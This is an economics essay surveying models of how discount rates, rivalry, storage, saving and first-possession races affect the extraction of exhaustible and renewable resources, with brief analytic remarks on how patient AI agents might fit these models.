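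| Initial stock | Free extraction, r = 10% | Free extraction, r = 5% | Capital needed for extraction, r = 10% | Capital needed for extraction, r = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 40 | 60 | 40 | 60 |
| 100 | 52 | 63 | 50 | 63 |
| 1,000 | 86 | 80 | 79 | 78 |
| 5,000 | 100 | 98 | 90 | 93 |

*Units extracted per year at the start.*

When extraction needs capital, a lower discount rate speeds up initial extraction for small stocks and very large ones. A stock of 5,000 units is so plentiful at first that its value is close to the cost of extraction, and patience lowers that cost. This matches Farzin's result that there are always at least two ranges of stock size in which the usual effect is reversed.

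An unlimited substitute also limits how long patience can make a stock last. In the example with free extraction, 5,000 units last 56 years at a discount rate of 10% and 62 years at 0.1%. The same change in the cake-eating problem would spread use over centuries. As r approaches zero, the owner uses close to 80 units a year, because the substitute will cost only about 20 per unit forever and there is no future shortage to save for. An agent that cares a lot about the year 3000 may still burn all its oil this century if it expects plenty of solar power.

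Dasgupta and Stiglitz suggest that something like this could have happened in sixteenth-century England. Once people knew of better ways to mine coal, it could have made sense to run down the forests. On the usual account, the cause ran the other way, and deforestation drove people to mine coal by making timber expensive.

Dasgupta and Stiglitz show that if there is a chance λ each year that someone will invent a substitute that makes the stock worthless, the stock's value must rise at r + λ until the invention to make holding it worthwhile. This risk therefore acts like a higher discount rate, as survival risk does. The effect is smaller if the substitute would only reduce the stock's value.

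### Copper, coal, oil and old forests

Stollery (1990), in *The discount rate and resource extraction*, used simulations to measure these opposing effects in the copper and bituminous coal industries. Stollery credits both Farzin and the economist Philip Neher with the underlying theory. At the discount rates estimated for these industries, the effects roughly cancelled out, so a change in the discount rate had almost no effect on extraction. Stollery concluded that mining firms with higher discount rates than society's do not necessarily extract too fast.

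This result does not extend to agents with discount rates close to zero. Capital costs cannot fall below zero, so at very low rates, greater patience reduces them only slightly. But in the cake-eating problem, each halving of a low discount rate still halves the speed of use.

In the oil industry, investment can matter more than the speed of extraction. *The End of Oil* (Kellogg, 2024) models producers who pay for wells up front, after which oil flows at almost no extra cost and the flow declines by a fixed percentage each year. Such an owner mostly decides when to drill, and Hotelling's reasoning applies to that decision. Kellogg gives Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates a discount rate of 3% and other producers 9%. In the model, the three patient producers have much more to gain from keeping oil for later.

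Kellogg then asks what producers would do if they knew that demand for oil would fall to zero over 75 years. They might hurry to sell their oil, or they might drill fewer wells because each well would have less time to pay off. The second effect was stronger overall, and foreseeing the decline reduced total extraction by a further 4.8% compared with being surprised by it. When Kellogg assumed that investments paid off immediately, foresight instead raised total extraction by 2.3%. When all producers also had a discount rate of 3%, foresight raised it by 11%. Patient owners had been saving more oil for the distant future, so they had more reason to change their plans when that market disappeared.

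Forests provide another exception, because felling old trees can be an investment. In *A Note on High Discount Rates and Depletion of Primary Forests* (Bulte and van Soest, 1996), a firm has the right to log a forest for 50 years. The old forest has no net growth, since decay cancels out new wood. After the firm removes some of the large trees, the smaller ones get more light and the forest starts to grow again, by 5% a year in the paper's simulations. A patient firm puts more weight on that later growth, so it has a reason to log the old forest sooner. Over part of the range studied, raising the discount rate therefore made the old forest last longer. At higher rates, raising it further sped up depletion, as it usually does.

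This result holds regardless of the cost of capital, but it assumes that the firm values a forest only for its timber. An agent that wanted old trees to remain standing would have no reason to replace them with faster-growing young ones.

### A discount rate that falls over time

Dugan and Trimborn (2020), in *The Optimal Extraction of Non-Renewable Resources under Hyperbolic Discounting*, found that hyperbolic discounting can slow depletion. This may seem surprising, because hyperbolic discounting puts a high discount rate on the near future.

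To make a fair comparison, they set the two kinds of discounting so that a constant stream of utility has the same present value under both. The hyperbolic planner gives utility t years away a weight of (1 + ht)^(−m), so its discount rate starts at hm and falls towards zero. The constant rate that gives the same present value is r = h(m − 1). With free extraction, the share of the stock used per year is initially

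- r/α = h(m − 1)/α with a constant discount rate, and
- h(m − α)/α with hyperbolic discounting, provided that m is greater than α.

If α is 1, these are equal. If α is above 1, the hyperbolic planner starts more slowly. In both cases it has more of the stock left at every later time, because it knows it will value the distant future highly and saves for it from the start.

For example, if h is 0.02 and m is 2, the hyperbolic discount rate starts at 4%, reaches 2% after 50 years and continues to fall, while the matching constant rate is 2%. With logarithmic utility, both planners start by using 2% of the stock a year. After a century, the constant-rate planner has 14% of the stock left and the hyperbolic planner has 33%. After 500 years, the constant-rate planner has less than 0.01% left and the hyperbolic planner still has 9%.

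Dugan and Trimborn concentrate on values of α of at least 1, which they regard as realistic for people. An artificial agent could have a much lower α, which changes the result of their formula. With an α of 0.5 and the same discounting, the hyperbolic planner starts by using 6% of the stock a year instead of 4%, and has less of the stock left for more than fifty years.

The result also depends on the planner sticking to its plan. In their model, the discount rate falls with the calendar date, so the planner becomes more patient as the years pass. The hyperbolic agents described earlier start again at the high rate every day. With logarithmic utility, such an agent would keep planning to save more later but always use 2% of what remains, the same share as the planner with a constant rate.

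Adding capital changes the early years here too. When Dugan and Trimborn used American data to simulate an economy that also builds up capital, extraction under hyperbolic discounting was faster for about the first 25 years and slower after that.

### Build early, use late

With no rivals, a patient agent with diminishing returns usually has good reason to use a fixed stock slowly. It may still invest heavily at the start. Suppose building a road into a forest would lower an agent's utility by 30 units but save it one unit of hauling effort every year from now on. An agent with a discount rate of 5% values the savings at 21 units and doesn't build the road. An agent with a discount rate of 0.1% values them at 1,001 units and builds it immediately, since waiting a year would gain it only 0.03 units and lose it one unit of savings.

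A patient agent has a strong reason to invest in things that lower costs for a long time or get more out of each tonne, but less reason to invest in speed. With logarithmic utility and a million tonnes of ore, an agent with a discount rate of 5% extracts about 48,000 tonnes in the first year, while one with a discount rate of 0.1% extracts about 1,000 and can manage with a far smaller mine. An AI system that builds durable roads and mines therefore may not intend to use the ore soon.

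The patient agent might even extract ore early and store it, because it gains little by delaying the cost of extraction. Delaying a cost of 100 units by a year saves about 5 units for an agent with a discount rate of 5%, but only 0.1 units for one with a rate of 0.1%. If the ore didn't deteriorate in storage, the patient agent would dig it up years before it needed it if digging was slightly cheaper then.

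## Several claimants drawing on one stock

In a common pool, anything one user leaves may go to another. Firms with adjacent gas fields, for example, can siphon gas from under one another's land (Long 2010, *Dynamic Games in the Economics of Natural Resources*). Long's survey of such problems also covers less obvious common pools, such as the effectiveness of a pesticide, which each farmer's spraying reduces for all the others.

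In the models below, nobody can claim any part of the stock or store what they take, so extraction and use are the same act. The models isolate how patience affects the speed of extraction when there are rivals.

### Rules that depend only on the stock

How much each user should take depends on what the others will do. Economists usually deal with this by looking for a Markov-perfect equilibrium. *Markov Perfect Equilibrium* (Maskin and Tirole, 2001) defines a Markov strategy as one that depends only on past events that still affect payoffs. In a common pool, that means the strategy depends only on the size of the remaining stock. An example is "take 5% of whatever is left", which would no longer be a Markov strategy if it added "unless someone took more last year". In a Markov-perfect equilibrium, every user has a Markov strategy, and none could do better by changing its own, whatever the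 size of the stock.

This leaves out threats of retaliation. If a user takes twice its usual amount, its rivals find a smaller stock next period and apply their usual rule to it. The restriction is less severe than it looks, because a user gains nothing by reacting to the past if its rivals don't, as Amir and Nannerup (2000) explain in *Information Structure and the Tragedy of the Commons in Resource Extraction*. Even users with perfect memories could therefore be in an equilibrium where no one reacts to the past.

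### The fish war

The best-known model of this kind is in *The Great Fish War* (Levhari and Mirman, 1980). Two countries fish the same waters, and the fish they leave breed. Each country gets logarithmic utility (α = 1) from its own catch.

Levhari and Mirman solved the model backwards from a final year. The method is easiest to follow for a stock that doesn't grow. In the final year, the two users split whatever is left. In the year before, each knows that it will get half of anything that remains. With a discount factor β of 0.9, they take 69% of the stock between them that year. A year earlier, they take 54%. As the final year moves further into the future, their joint share approaches 18%. For a sole owner, the same calculation gives 53%, 37% and eventually 10%.

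With n users and no final year, the joint share is

n(1−β) / (1 + (n−1)(1−β)).

For two users, this is 18% at a β of 0.9 and 2% at 0.99, compared with 10% and 1% for a sole owner. So patience still leads to conservation, but rivals use the stock faster than a sole owner would, and the ratio of the two rates approaches the number of users, n, as β approaches 1. Ten users use the stock 5.3 times as fast as a sole owner at a β of 0.9, and 9.2 times as fast at 0.99.

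The formula implies that, with logarithmic utility, n users with a discount rate of r deplete a stock exactly as fast as one owner with a discount rate of nr. A hundred users with a rate of 0.01% therefore behave like a single owner with a rate of 1%. *Comparing Open-Loop with Markov Equilibria in a Class of Differential Games* proves a related result for a wider class of models, in which rivalry has the same effect as adding a constant to the discount rate.

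Patience also affects how many fish survive. Suppose next year's stock is the square root of what the countries leave this year, and unfished waters hold a stock of 1.

| | Long-run stock, β = 0.9 | Yearly catch, β = 0.9 | Long-run stock, β = 0.99 | Yearly catch, β = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two countries that cooperate | 0.45 | 0.248 | 0.50 | 0.250 |
| Two rivals | 0.29 | 0.206 | 0.33 | 0.221 |

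The rivals take a larger share of the fish each year than cooperating countries would, but they end up with a smaller catch because fewer fish are left to breed. Patience helps them, but even as β approaches 1 they keep only a third of the unfished stock, whereas cooperating countries would keep half.

If the stock instead grows by a fixed percentage each year, patience can determine whether it survives. Amir and Nannerup compare outcomes with and without overuse. A sole owner with logarithmic utility lets the stock grow if its growth rate is above the discount rate r, but two rivals let it grow only if its growth rate is above 2r. With growth of 1.5% a year and a discount rate of 1%, a sole owner's stock would keep growing, while two rivals' stock would halve about every 136 years. If the rivals' discount rate were 0.5%, their stock would grow too.

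### Why sharing leads to overuse

The countries overuse the stock because each catches more when the other leaves more fish, not merely because they share the stock. Amir and Nannerup show that if each country must fix its whole schedule of catches in advance, the countries choose the same total catches as they would if they cooperated. A country that leaves a fish in the sea then gets the whole benefit, because the other's schedule stays the same. In the Markov-perfect equilibrium, the other country responds to the larger stock by catching more, so it takes part of what its rival saves.

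Amir and Nannerup suggest that regulators could use this. Each user would submit a schedule of catches, and the regulator would hold each user to its own. If the others kept to their schedules, no user could gain by breaking its own. But the proposal relies on strict conditions, including that the stock grows predictably and that one user's catch doesn't affect the price another gets.

More users make the problem worse. Antoniadou, Koulovatianos and Mirman (2007), in *Strategic Exploitation of a Common-Property Resource under Uncertainty*, prove that adding a user always raises the total share taken, provided the game has exactly one equilibrium in which all users take the same fixed share. Random growth has no effect on how much anyone takes in the original fish war, but they show that this is a special feature of that model. In a more general version, greater risk can either reduce or worsen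 overuse.

### Goals with weaker diminishing returns

Logarithmic utility turns out to be a favorable case for conservation. Mitra and Sorger study a stock that never grows, with users whose α lies between 0 and 1. Suppose each of n users takes a share A of the stock every period, and one of them considers leaving an extra unit. Next period, its rivals will take (n−1)A of that unit, so only 1−(n−1)A will remain for the user. On the other hand, everyone's use shrinks by a factor of 1−nA each period, so a unit will be worth (1−nA)^(−α) times as much by then. In equilibrium, the user is indifferent between taking the unit and leaving it, which gives

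(1−(n−1)A) / (1−nA)^α = 1/β.

With one user, this is the sole owner's cake-eating rule. When α is 1, it gives the fish-war formula. The table shows the share of the stock used each period.

| α | One owner, β = 0.9 | One owner, β = 0.99 | One owner, β = 0.999 | Two users, β = 0.9 | Two users, β = 0.99 | Two users, β = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 18% | 2% | 0.2% |
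| 0.75 | 13% | 1.3% | 0.13% | 30% | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 19% | 2% | 0.2% | 61% | 25% | 9% |
| 0.25 | 34% | 4% | 0.4% | 95% | 92% | 91% |

In the last row, patience matters a great deal for an owner but hardly at all for two rivals. Even if β is exactly 1, the rivals use 91% of the stock in the first period.

Suppose both users have a β of 1 and an α of 0.25, and each takes 46% of the stock. If one user leaves a unit, it can expect to have 54% of it next period, because the rival would take the rest. By then, use will have fallen to about 9% of its present level, which makes a unit worth 1.84 times as much. Since 0.54 × 1.84 is about 1, the user gains nothing by waiting. Greater patience can't help, because the loss to the rival doesn't depend on discounting.

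A rival lowers the return on anything a user leaves, which is a reason for the user to take more now. It also means the user will have less later, which is a reason to save. With logarithmic utility these effects cancel, and the user's best reply is to take 1−β of whatever its rival leaves. If β is 0.99 and the rival takes 1% of the stock, the user takes 0.99%.

With a lower α, the first effect is stronger, so each user responds to heavier extraction by the other by taking more. Suppose β is 0.99, α is 0.25, and one user starts by taking 4%, as a sole owner would. By Mitra and Sorger's formula, the other's best reply is to take 14%. The best reply to 14% is 34%, the best reply to 34% is 48%, and the replies then settle at about 46% each. These steps are only a way of finding the equilibrium, since users in the model adopt their final rules from the start. But they show how two patient agents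 can end up emptying a stock that either would have conserved alone.

Going from two users to three can be enough to cause this. With an α of 0.5, two users take 61% of the stock per period at a β of 0.9, 25% at 0.99 and 9% at 0.999. Three users take 85%, 76% and 75% at the same values of β.

### Two results about patience

Mitra and Sorger prove that if all users become more patient, together they deplete the stock more slowly. If there are two users with the same α, this happens even when only one of them becomes more patient. The effect may be tiny, as in the case of 92% and 91%, but in this model greater patience never makes the group extract faster.

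They also prove that if two users differ only in patience, the more patient one gets less in every period. Here is what happens when one has a β of 0.9 and the other a β of 0.99:

| α | Taken each period by the impatient user | Taken each period by the patient user | Patient user's share of the whole stock in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.9% | 0.9% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 29% | 21% | 43% |
| 0.25 | 49% | 44% | 47% |

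With logarithmic utility, the patient user keeps conserving and its rival gets more than nine tenths of the stock. With an α of 0.25, the patient user extracts almost as fast as its rival and gets nearly half. An observer who saw only these extraction rates might conclude that both users were impatient.

The patient user takes less because, given how its rival behaves, taking more would lower its own discounted total. But it still loses a great deal by sharing. If α is 0.5 and each user could trade its access to the common pool for secure ownership of part of the stock, the impatient user would want at least 41% of the stock, while the patient one would accept 5%. So although patience makes an agent slower to extract from an open stock, it can make the agent much keener to own one.

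How much a user takes depends on the shape of its goal as well as its patience. Of two equally patient users, the one with the lower α takes more. When both users have a β of 0.99, for example, one with an α of 0.25 takes 21% of the stock each period, and a rival with an α of 0.75 takes 7%.

### Perfect patience

A sole owner with a β of 1 has no best plan, but a rival can remove this problem, because a user who waits then loses out. Mitra and Sorger show that with a β of 1 there is exactly one equilibrium in which all users take the same fixed share, provided that α is below (n−1)/n, where n is the number of users (0.5 for two users). If α is at or above this limit, there is no such equilibrium, because the users' joint share falls towards zero as β approaches 1, just as a sole owner's does.

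The model allows a β slightly above 1, which means that users care more about the next period than this one. There can then be two equilibria. With two users, an α of 0.25 and a β of 1.05, the users take either 20% or 88% of the stock each period. Both users prefer the 20% equilibrium, but neither can reach it by changing only its own rule.

### When users can act at any moment

In Mitra and Sorger's model, users act once per period. In the continuous-time version that Clemhout and Wan studied in 1989, users can adjust their extraction at any moment. Mitra and Sorger point out that the condition on α is very different in that version, where an equilibrium in which users take fixed shares exists only if α is above (n−1)/n, even when β is below 1.

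When it exists, the n users together extract at a yearly rate of

nr / (1 − n(1−α)).

With two users and a discount rate of 1%, the formula gives a rate of 2% a year for an α of 1, 4% for 0.75, 20% for 0.55 and 100% for 0.51. The rate grows without limit as α falls toward 0.5. Below 0.5, the formula gives a negative number, and there is no equilibrium of this kind.

*Markov-Perfect Nash Equilibria in a Class of Resource Games* (Sorger, 1996) helps to explain what happens there. In its model, equipment limits how fast each user can extract. Sorger derives the exact condition under which everyone extracting at full speed until nothing is left is an equilibrium. For a stock that doesn't grow, the condition is that α is at most (n−1)/n, whatever the discount rate.

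Suppose two users share a stock, and one slows down enough to leave one more unit in the ground. The stock then lasts slightly longer, and since both go on extracting at full speed, each gets half of the extra unit. The user who slowed down gives up a unit at its marginal value but gets half a unit back at its average value, because that half comes from extracting at full speed for longer. With an α of 0.25, the average value of a unit is 1/(1−α), or 1.33, times its marginal value, so the user gets back only 0.67 times what it gave up, even without discounting. With an α of 0.75, the average value is four times the marginal value, so the user gets back twice what it gave up, and a patient user will slow down.

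The length of a period helps explain the difference between the two ways of modeling time. In Mitra and Sorger's model, it limits how fast users can empty the stock. Two very patient users with an α of 0.25 take about 91% of the stock per period, whether a period lasts a year or a day, so less than 0.1% is left after three periods. With logarithmic utility, users take proportionally smaller shares when periods are shorter, so the stock lasts about the same number of years. If software agents with a low α shared a stock and could act many times a second, the speed of their equipment would determine how long the stock lasted.

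### Equilibria with less overuse

The results so far are mostly about users who take a fixed share of the stock or extract at full speed. Long reports that even for a stock that doesn't grow, there is generally a continuum of equilibria in which users follow more complicated rules. Clemhout and Wan (1994) revisited this multiplicity of equilibria for continuous-time models in *The Nonuniqueness of Markovian Strategy Equilibrium*.

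In Sorger's example, three users with an α of 0.5 and a discount rate of 10% share a renewable stock that can at first double in a year if left alone and grows more slowly as it nears its maximum. Emptying it at full speed is one equilibrium, but in infinitely many others some of the stock survives forever, although always less than the users would keep if they cooperated. In some of these, a stock that starts high enough stays close to the cooperative level for as long as one likes before it falls.

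Lowering the discount rate doesn't remove the rush from this example, because Sorger's condition for the rush still holds as the rate approaches zero. But the condition that guarantees the better equilibria is easier to meet when users are patient. So patience can make conservation possible in a common pool, but it doesn't ensure it.

Dutta and Sundaram (1993), in *The Tragedy of the Commons?*, show that a Markov-perfect equilibrium need not involve any overuse. In one of their examples, the users extract too little. Users can follow a rule of taking little while the stock is above some level and a lot once it falls below. Each user then has a reason to keep the stock above that level, even though nobody can make threats and the rule doesn't depend on anyone's past behavior. Dutta and Sundaram also prove that the users always do worse than they could by cooperating, so the outcome is inefficient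 even without overuse.

The theory doesn't determine which of these equilibria users will reach. In *An Experimental Study of a Common Property Renewable Resource Game in Continuous Time*, pairs of people ended up at several different stock levels. Those who followed simple rules of thumb kept the stock about as high as in the best equilibrium. How aggressively people extracted the resource also depended on the initial stock.

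### How much patience still matters

In the models with fixed shares, patient agents extract faster when they have rivals than they would alone, but making them still more patient either slows them down or has almost no effect. These models therefore don't support the prediction, from the argument about AI agents, that greater patience makes an agent extract faster from a stock that rivals can reach.

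The extent to which rivals weaken the link between patience and conservation depends on α. If α is 1 or more, rivals speed up depletion by a factor of at most n, and halving a very low discount rate still roughly halves the speed of use. Estimates of α for people in the United Kingdom, at 1 to 1.5, fall in this range. The bolt-maker, whose α is 0, uses up a fixed stock immediately even if it is the sole owner.

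Rivals make the most difference to agents between the extremes. An agent with an α of 0.4 and a discount rate of 0.1% would take nearly three centuries to use half of a stock it owned alone, but a single rival like itself could be enough to make it extract as fast as it can. With an α of 0.8, it would take four such rivals.

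## Securing a stock privately by storing, saving or buying

The rival countries in the fish-war model eat whatever they catch. If they had freezers, each could catch fish now to keep them from the other and still eat them slowly. This is an obvious plan for a patient agent in a common pool, and it means the agent can extract a resource faster than it uses it.

### Emptying the pool into private stores

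*Private Storage of Common Property* (Gaudet, Moreaux and Salant, 2002) lists many real examples, including firms that stockpile oil, fishers who freeze fish, and people who clear forests to establish title to the land and then leave it uncultivated.

A user who leaves a unit in an open pool may lose it to someone else, but can keep it safe by moving it to a private store. So once users expect to profit from storage, each wants to fill its store before the pool runs out. Gaudet and colleagues find that extraction then accelerates until the pool is empty. In limiting cases the pool empties instantly, much as currency traders can suddenly buy up a central bank's reserves. Once the pool is empty, all the remaining stock is privately owned, and each owner has a sole owner's reasons to use its share slowly.

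This can also change which stocks an agent extracts first. An owner normally pumps oil from a field that is cheap to extract from before a more expensive one. But Gaudet and colleagues show that if the expensive field is a common pool, users may empty it before they touch any private reserves.

Storage can either reduce waste or add to it. Suppose many small users share a pool of 100 units for two years. Each unit costs 40 to extract, and once the users have used a total of q units in a year, another is worth 100 − q. Without storage, they extract in the first year until another unit is worth only its extraction cost. This means they use 60 units and leave 40 for the second year, when an extra unit will be worth 60. If storage is free, a user can profit by extracting a unit in the first year for 40 and keeping it for the second. The users therefore empty the pool in the first year and store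 about half of it.

| | Total value, β = 0.9 | Total value, β = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| One owner | 3,325 | 3,483 |
| Open pool without storage | 3,240 | 3,384 |
| Open pool with storage | 3,132 | 3,463 |

Storage spreads use more evenly over the two years, but it also makes users pay all the extraction costs in the first year. At a β of 0.9, the earlier costs outweigh the gain from more even use, so storage makes the outcome worse. At 0.99, paying early matters much less, and storage recovers about four fifths of the value that the open pool would otherwise waste. If extraction were free, storage would remove the waste completely.

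Storage costs are another source of waste. *Common Property Resources, Storage Facilities and Ownership Structures* (Sinn, 1984) models oil firms whose underground oil seeps into one another's land, but who can also store oil in private tanks that don't leak. If the initial stock is large enough, the firms first pump faster than they sell and fill their tanks. Once the ground is empty, they sell gradually from the tanks. The price rises faster than the interest rate throughout, since anyone holding oil must be compensated for seepage or for the cost of tanks. The firms therefore sell too much oil early on, and they also pay for tanks when they could have left the oil in the ground for free.

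The result depends on what firms expect of their neighbors. In Sinn's model, each firm expects its neighbors to extract and sell any oil that seeps across to them. In an earlier model by Murray Kemp and Ngo Van Long, firms have no reason to hurry because they expect their neighbors to leave that oil in the ground.

### Hoarding and extinction

Emptying a stock that can breed also destroys its future growth. Kremer and Morcom (2000), in *Elephants*, study animals that hunters kill for goods that can be stored, such as rhino horn. When dealers expect a species to become rare, they buy horn now to sell at a higher price later. Their purchases raise today's price, so hunters kill more animals, and the species does become rare.

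For example, suppose a herd of 75 animals grows by half after each year's hunt, and the world ends after two years. Killing an animal costs $10. Buyers want 40 animals a year at a price of $10 and 39 at $10.50, and the interest rate is 5%.

Whether everyone expects the herd to survive or die out, the expectation is self-fulfilling. If they expect it to survive, hunters kill 40 animals in the first year. The other 35 breed, leaving about 52 the next year, which is plenty for buyers at $10. Storage would lose money because the price doesn't rise. If everyone expects the herd to die out, dealers will want to stock up for the second year. Buyers would take 79 animals over the two years at $10 and then $10.50, which is more than the whole herd. The price therefore rises above the cost of killing, and hunters can profit by killing all 75 at once.

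Kremer and Morcom also solve a version with no final year, in which interest is the only cost of storage. After a species dies out, dealers sell from their stores while the price rises at the interest rate, until it reaches the most that any buyer will pay. If that maximum is twice the cost of killing the last animal, the stores last 14 years at an interest rate of 5%, 69 years at 1% and 693 years at 0.1%. The stockpile needed grows in proportion to the number of years. If the whole population is smaller than that stockpile, hunters may kill every animal immediately.

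A lower interest rate puts larger herds at risk. As the rate approaches zero, no unprotected herd is large enough to be safe, because the habitat can support only a limited number of animals. One hunter's patience doesn't have this effect, because the cost of holding stores depends on the interest rate. But if patient agents do most of the lending, or run the stores themselves and have no better investment, their patience makes hoarding cheaper.

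The historical evidence for the model is suggestive. Africa's elephant population fell from about 1.2 million in 1981 to just over 600,000 in 1989, while dealers in Hong Kong stockpiled ivory. After an improvement in tanning that Kremer and Morcom think made hides easier to store, hunters killed over four million bison for their hides on the southern Great Plains in the four years after 1870. However, better tanning could also have increased killing by making hides more useful, so the timing alone can't show that hoarding was responsible.

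In the model, a government that announces a future end to poaching may also set off a rush to kill and store animals before then. Kremer and Morcom suggest promising tough protection if the population falls below a threshold. If hunters believe the promise, the government never has to carry it out. If they don't believe it, the government could instead keep its own stockpile and threaten to sell it if the species became endangered, which would make private hoarding unprofitable.

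De Alessi (2004) objects that this approach ignores private ownership, which he sees as the greatest hope for elephants because it makes them more valuable alive. This is a fair criticism of the policy proposals' emphasis, but the model does include private ownership. It allows for one outcome in which a species is plentiful and open to all, and another in which it survives only as scarce private property. Kremer and Morcom also point out that fencing in elephants is expensive because they roam over huge areas.

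### Moving a growing asset to a safer place

A stored tusk doesn't grow, but many things that agents take from a common pool can earn a return elsewhere. In *The Voracity Effect* (Lane and Tornell, 1999), several powerful groups in a country with weak legal institutions use the government's budget to draw on the whole economy's capital. They can move what they take into a private asset that is secure but earns less. Aaron Tornell and Andrés Velasco introduced private storage into models of this kind in 1992.

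Let the common asset earn a return of g per year and the private asset a lower return of s. There are n users, and each moves a share x of the common asset into its private account every year. If a user leaves a unit in the pool, the unit earns g, but the other users take (n−1)x of it. If the user takes the unit, it earns s. The user is indifferent when

g − (n−1)x = s,

which gives

x = (g − s)/(n−1).

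The user would leave as much as possible in the pool if the others took less than this share, and would take as much as possible if they took more. So storing at a moderate rate can suit all users only if each takes exactly this share.

The formula contains neither the discount rate r nor the elasticity of marginal utility α. Users don't have to consume what they take, so they only need to compare the return on a unit left in the pool with the return on a unit in their own account. Their patience determines how fast they consume their wealth.

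Suppose two users share a common asset of 1,000 units. The asset grows at g = 5% a year if left alone, and private stores grow at s = 2%. Each user takes 3% of the common asset a year, so it shrinks by 1% a year. Both have logarithmic utility, but one has a discount rate of 0.1% and the other 2%. At first, each takes 30 units a year. The patient user consumes about 1 and stores 29, while the other consumes 20 and stores 10. After a century, the patient user has about 6,300 units stored privately and the other has about 630. In the fish war, the patient user ended up with much less than its rival because it could not store what it took.

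A windfall makes this kind of pool shrink faster. If g rises from 5% to 6%, each user takes 4% instead of 3%. Total extraction rises from 6% to 8%, so the common asset now shrinks by 2% a year. Lane and Tornell call this the voracity effect. Adding users reduces total extraction, unlike in the fish war. With ten users and the original returns, each takes a third of a percent, and the common asset grows by 1.7% a year. This matches Lane and Tornell's finding that spreading power among more groups leads to faster growth. Claeys and Maravalle, in *Policy Rent Seeking, Growth and Inequality in a Model with Voracity*, find that the voracity effect is weaker when some groups have more bargaining power than others.

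In another equilibrium, everyone extracts as fast as possible. If physical or legal limits allow each user to take up to 50% of the common asset per year, and each expects the other to do so, a unit left in the pool has a return of 5% − 50% = −45%. Each user does better by taking everything it can and earning 2%. This holds for every discount rate and every α. In the continuous-time models without storage, diminishing returns could prevent a rush because users had to consume whatever they took.

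Patience can make a better equilibrium possible, though. Suppose both users have a discount rate of 1% and logarithmic utility, and neither has any private savings yet. If each takes only the 1% a year that it wants to consume, a unit left in the pool earns 5% − 1% = 4%. That is more than the private return, so neither user wants to store anything. This works whenever r is below (g − s)/(n−1), which is 3% here. The same two users could therefore end up in any of three situations:

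| Taken by each user per year | Return on a unit left in the pool | Growth of the common asset |
|---|---|---|
| 1%, all of it consumed | 4% | 3% |
| 3%, most of it stored | 2% | −1% |
| 50%, nearly all of it stored | −45% | −95% |

*Continuous yearly rates. In the last row, half the common asset is gone in about nine months.*

Very patient users meet the condition for the first row easily, but they still need to expect restraint from each other.

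Users have a reason to spread extraction over time if each extra unit costs more to extract than the last. Dutta and Rowat, in *The Road to Extinction*, find that as this rise in costs disappears, access to capital markets leads users to empty a common pool instantly. Access can still make the users better off when the stock is very abundant or very scarce. *The commons with capital markets* uses a two-period model and finds that access generally speeds extinction but also helps users spread their consumption over time.

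### Acquiring resources by saving

A patient agent may not need to seize resources where property is secure, because it can save more of its income than others do and buy resources from owners who would rather have money now. The economist Frank Ramsey conjectured in 1928 that the most patient people would eventually own all the capital, and Robert Becker analyzed the idea formally in 1980.

Borissov and Pakhnin (2016), in *Economic Growth and Property Rights on Natural Resources*, extend this result to exhaustible resources. In their model, people with logarithmic utility earn wages and can save by buying machines or parts of a resource stock, but they cannot borrow against future wages. From some date onward, only the people with the highest β have any savings, and everyone else lives on wages.

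The interest rate explains why. With logarithmic utility, a person wants consumption to grow by a factor of β(1 + i) each year, where i is the interest rate. In the long run, i settles at the level where the most patient people want their consumption to grow as fast as the economy. Less patient people want slower growth, so they consume more now and run down their savings. Since they can't borrow, they stop when their savings reach zero.

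A patient agent gets much more of a resource when it owns a share securely than when it draws on an open pool. In the earlier example with logarithmic utility, a user with a β of 0.99 got only 8% of an open pool that it shared with a user whose β was 0.9. If each instead owns half securely, the patient user gets its full half, and after 50 periods it owns more than 99% of what is left. If there are also wages and machines, it can buy part of the other user's share.

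The patient owners then extract slowly. In Borissov and Pakhnin's model, they use a share 1 − β of the remaining resource each year, where β is their discount factor. If the public owns the resource and votes on how much to extract, β is instead the discount factor of the median voter, ranked by patience. The model bans private storage under public ownership, so nobody can buy extracted resources and hoard them. If the discount rate is 0.1% for the most patient people and 2% for the median voter, extracting half the resource takes 693 years under private ownership and 35 years under public ownership.

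Borissov and Pakhnin give a reason to doubt that this favors private ownership. Private ownership leads to more inequality, which can cause unrest and make owners less certain of keeping their property. People may then become less patient or spend more on protection. If inequality is severe enough, the economy can grow more slowly than under public ownership. Borissov and Pakhnin also show that, with a suitable tax on capital income, private ownership can produce both less inequality and faster growth than public ownership.

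An AI agent could acquire resources in this way only if it could own property, directly or through someone acting for it, and kept the same goals for a long time. Even then, patience alone would increase its share of wealth slowly. Suppose an agent with a discount rate of 0.1% a year starts with 0.01% of the world's wealth, and everyone has logarithmic utility, earns the same return and lives off their wealth. If everyone else discounts at 5%, the agent takes 193 years to own half of the world's wealth. If they discount at 0.5%, the figure that HM Treasury uses for pure time preference, it takes about 2,300 years.

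Better investments could matter much more than patience. An agent that was no more patient than anyone else but earned 12% a year while others earned 2% would own half of everything in 98 years. Its wealth would be a sign of investing skill rather than patience.

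## Racing to make the first claim

Sometimes the first agent to claim a stock gets all of it. *Property Law* (Lueck and Miceli, 2004) uses the American bison to show that the effects of a first-claim rule depend on what counts as a claim. If hunters own only the bison they kill, they overuse the herd, like the users of any common pool. If the first person to claim the living herd owns all of it, people may waste effort racing to claim it, but the herd is not harmed. In practice, hunters owned only what they killed, because guarding a live herd cost too much.

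The first agent to claim a whole stock therefore wins the race to own it, and can still extract and use it as slowly as any sole owner would.

### The best date and the racing date

*Optimal timing of innovations* (Barzel, 1968) analyzed this kind of race between inventors. *First Possession Versus Optimal Timing* (Haddock, 1986) applied the analysis to land, and *The Rule of First Possession and the Design of the Law* (Lueck, 1995) developed it into a theory of property law.

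In Lueck and Miceli's version, anyone can pay a one-time cost C to own a piece of land forever. The land's yearly income grows at rate g, perhaps because the population is growing, and g is lower than the discount rate r.

Suppose only one agent can claim the land. If it waits another year, it loses that year's income but saves rC by paying the cost a year later. It should therefore wait until

income = rC.

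At that point the land is worth rC/(r−g), which is more than it costs, so the agent makes a profit of gC/(r−g).

Now suppose several identical agents can claim the land. If everyone expected a claim on the lone claimant's date, one of them could move slightly earlier and take nearly all the profit. Another could then move earlier still. This stops only when the land is worth exactly what it costs to claim, which happens when

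income = (r−g)C.

Income grows at rate g, so the race takes place too early by

(1/g) ln(r/(r−g)) years.

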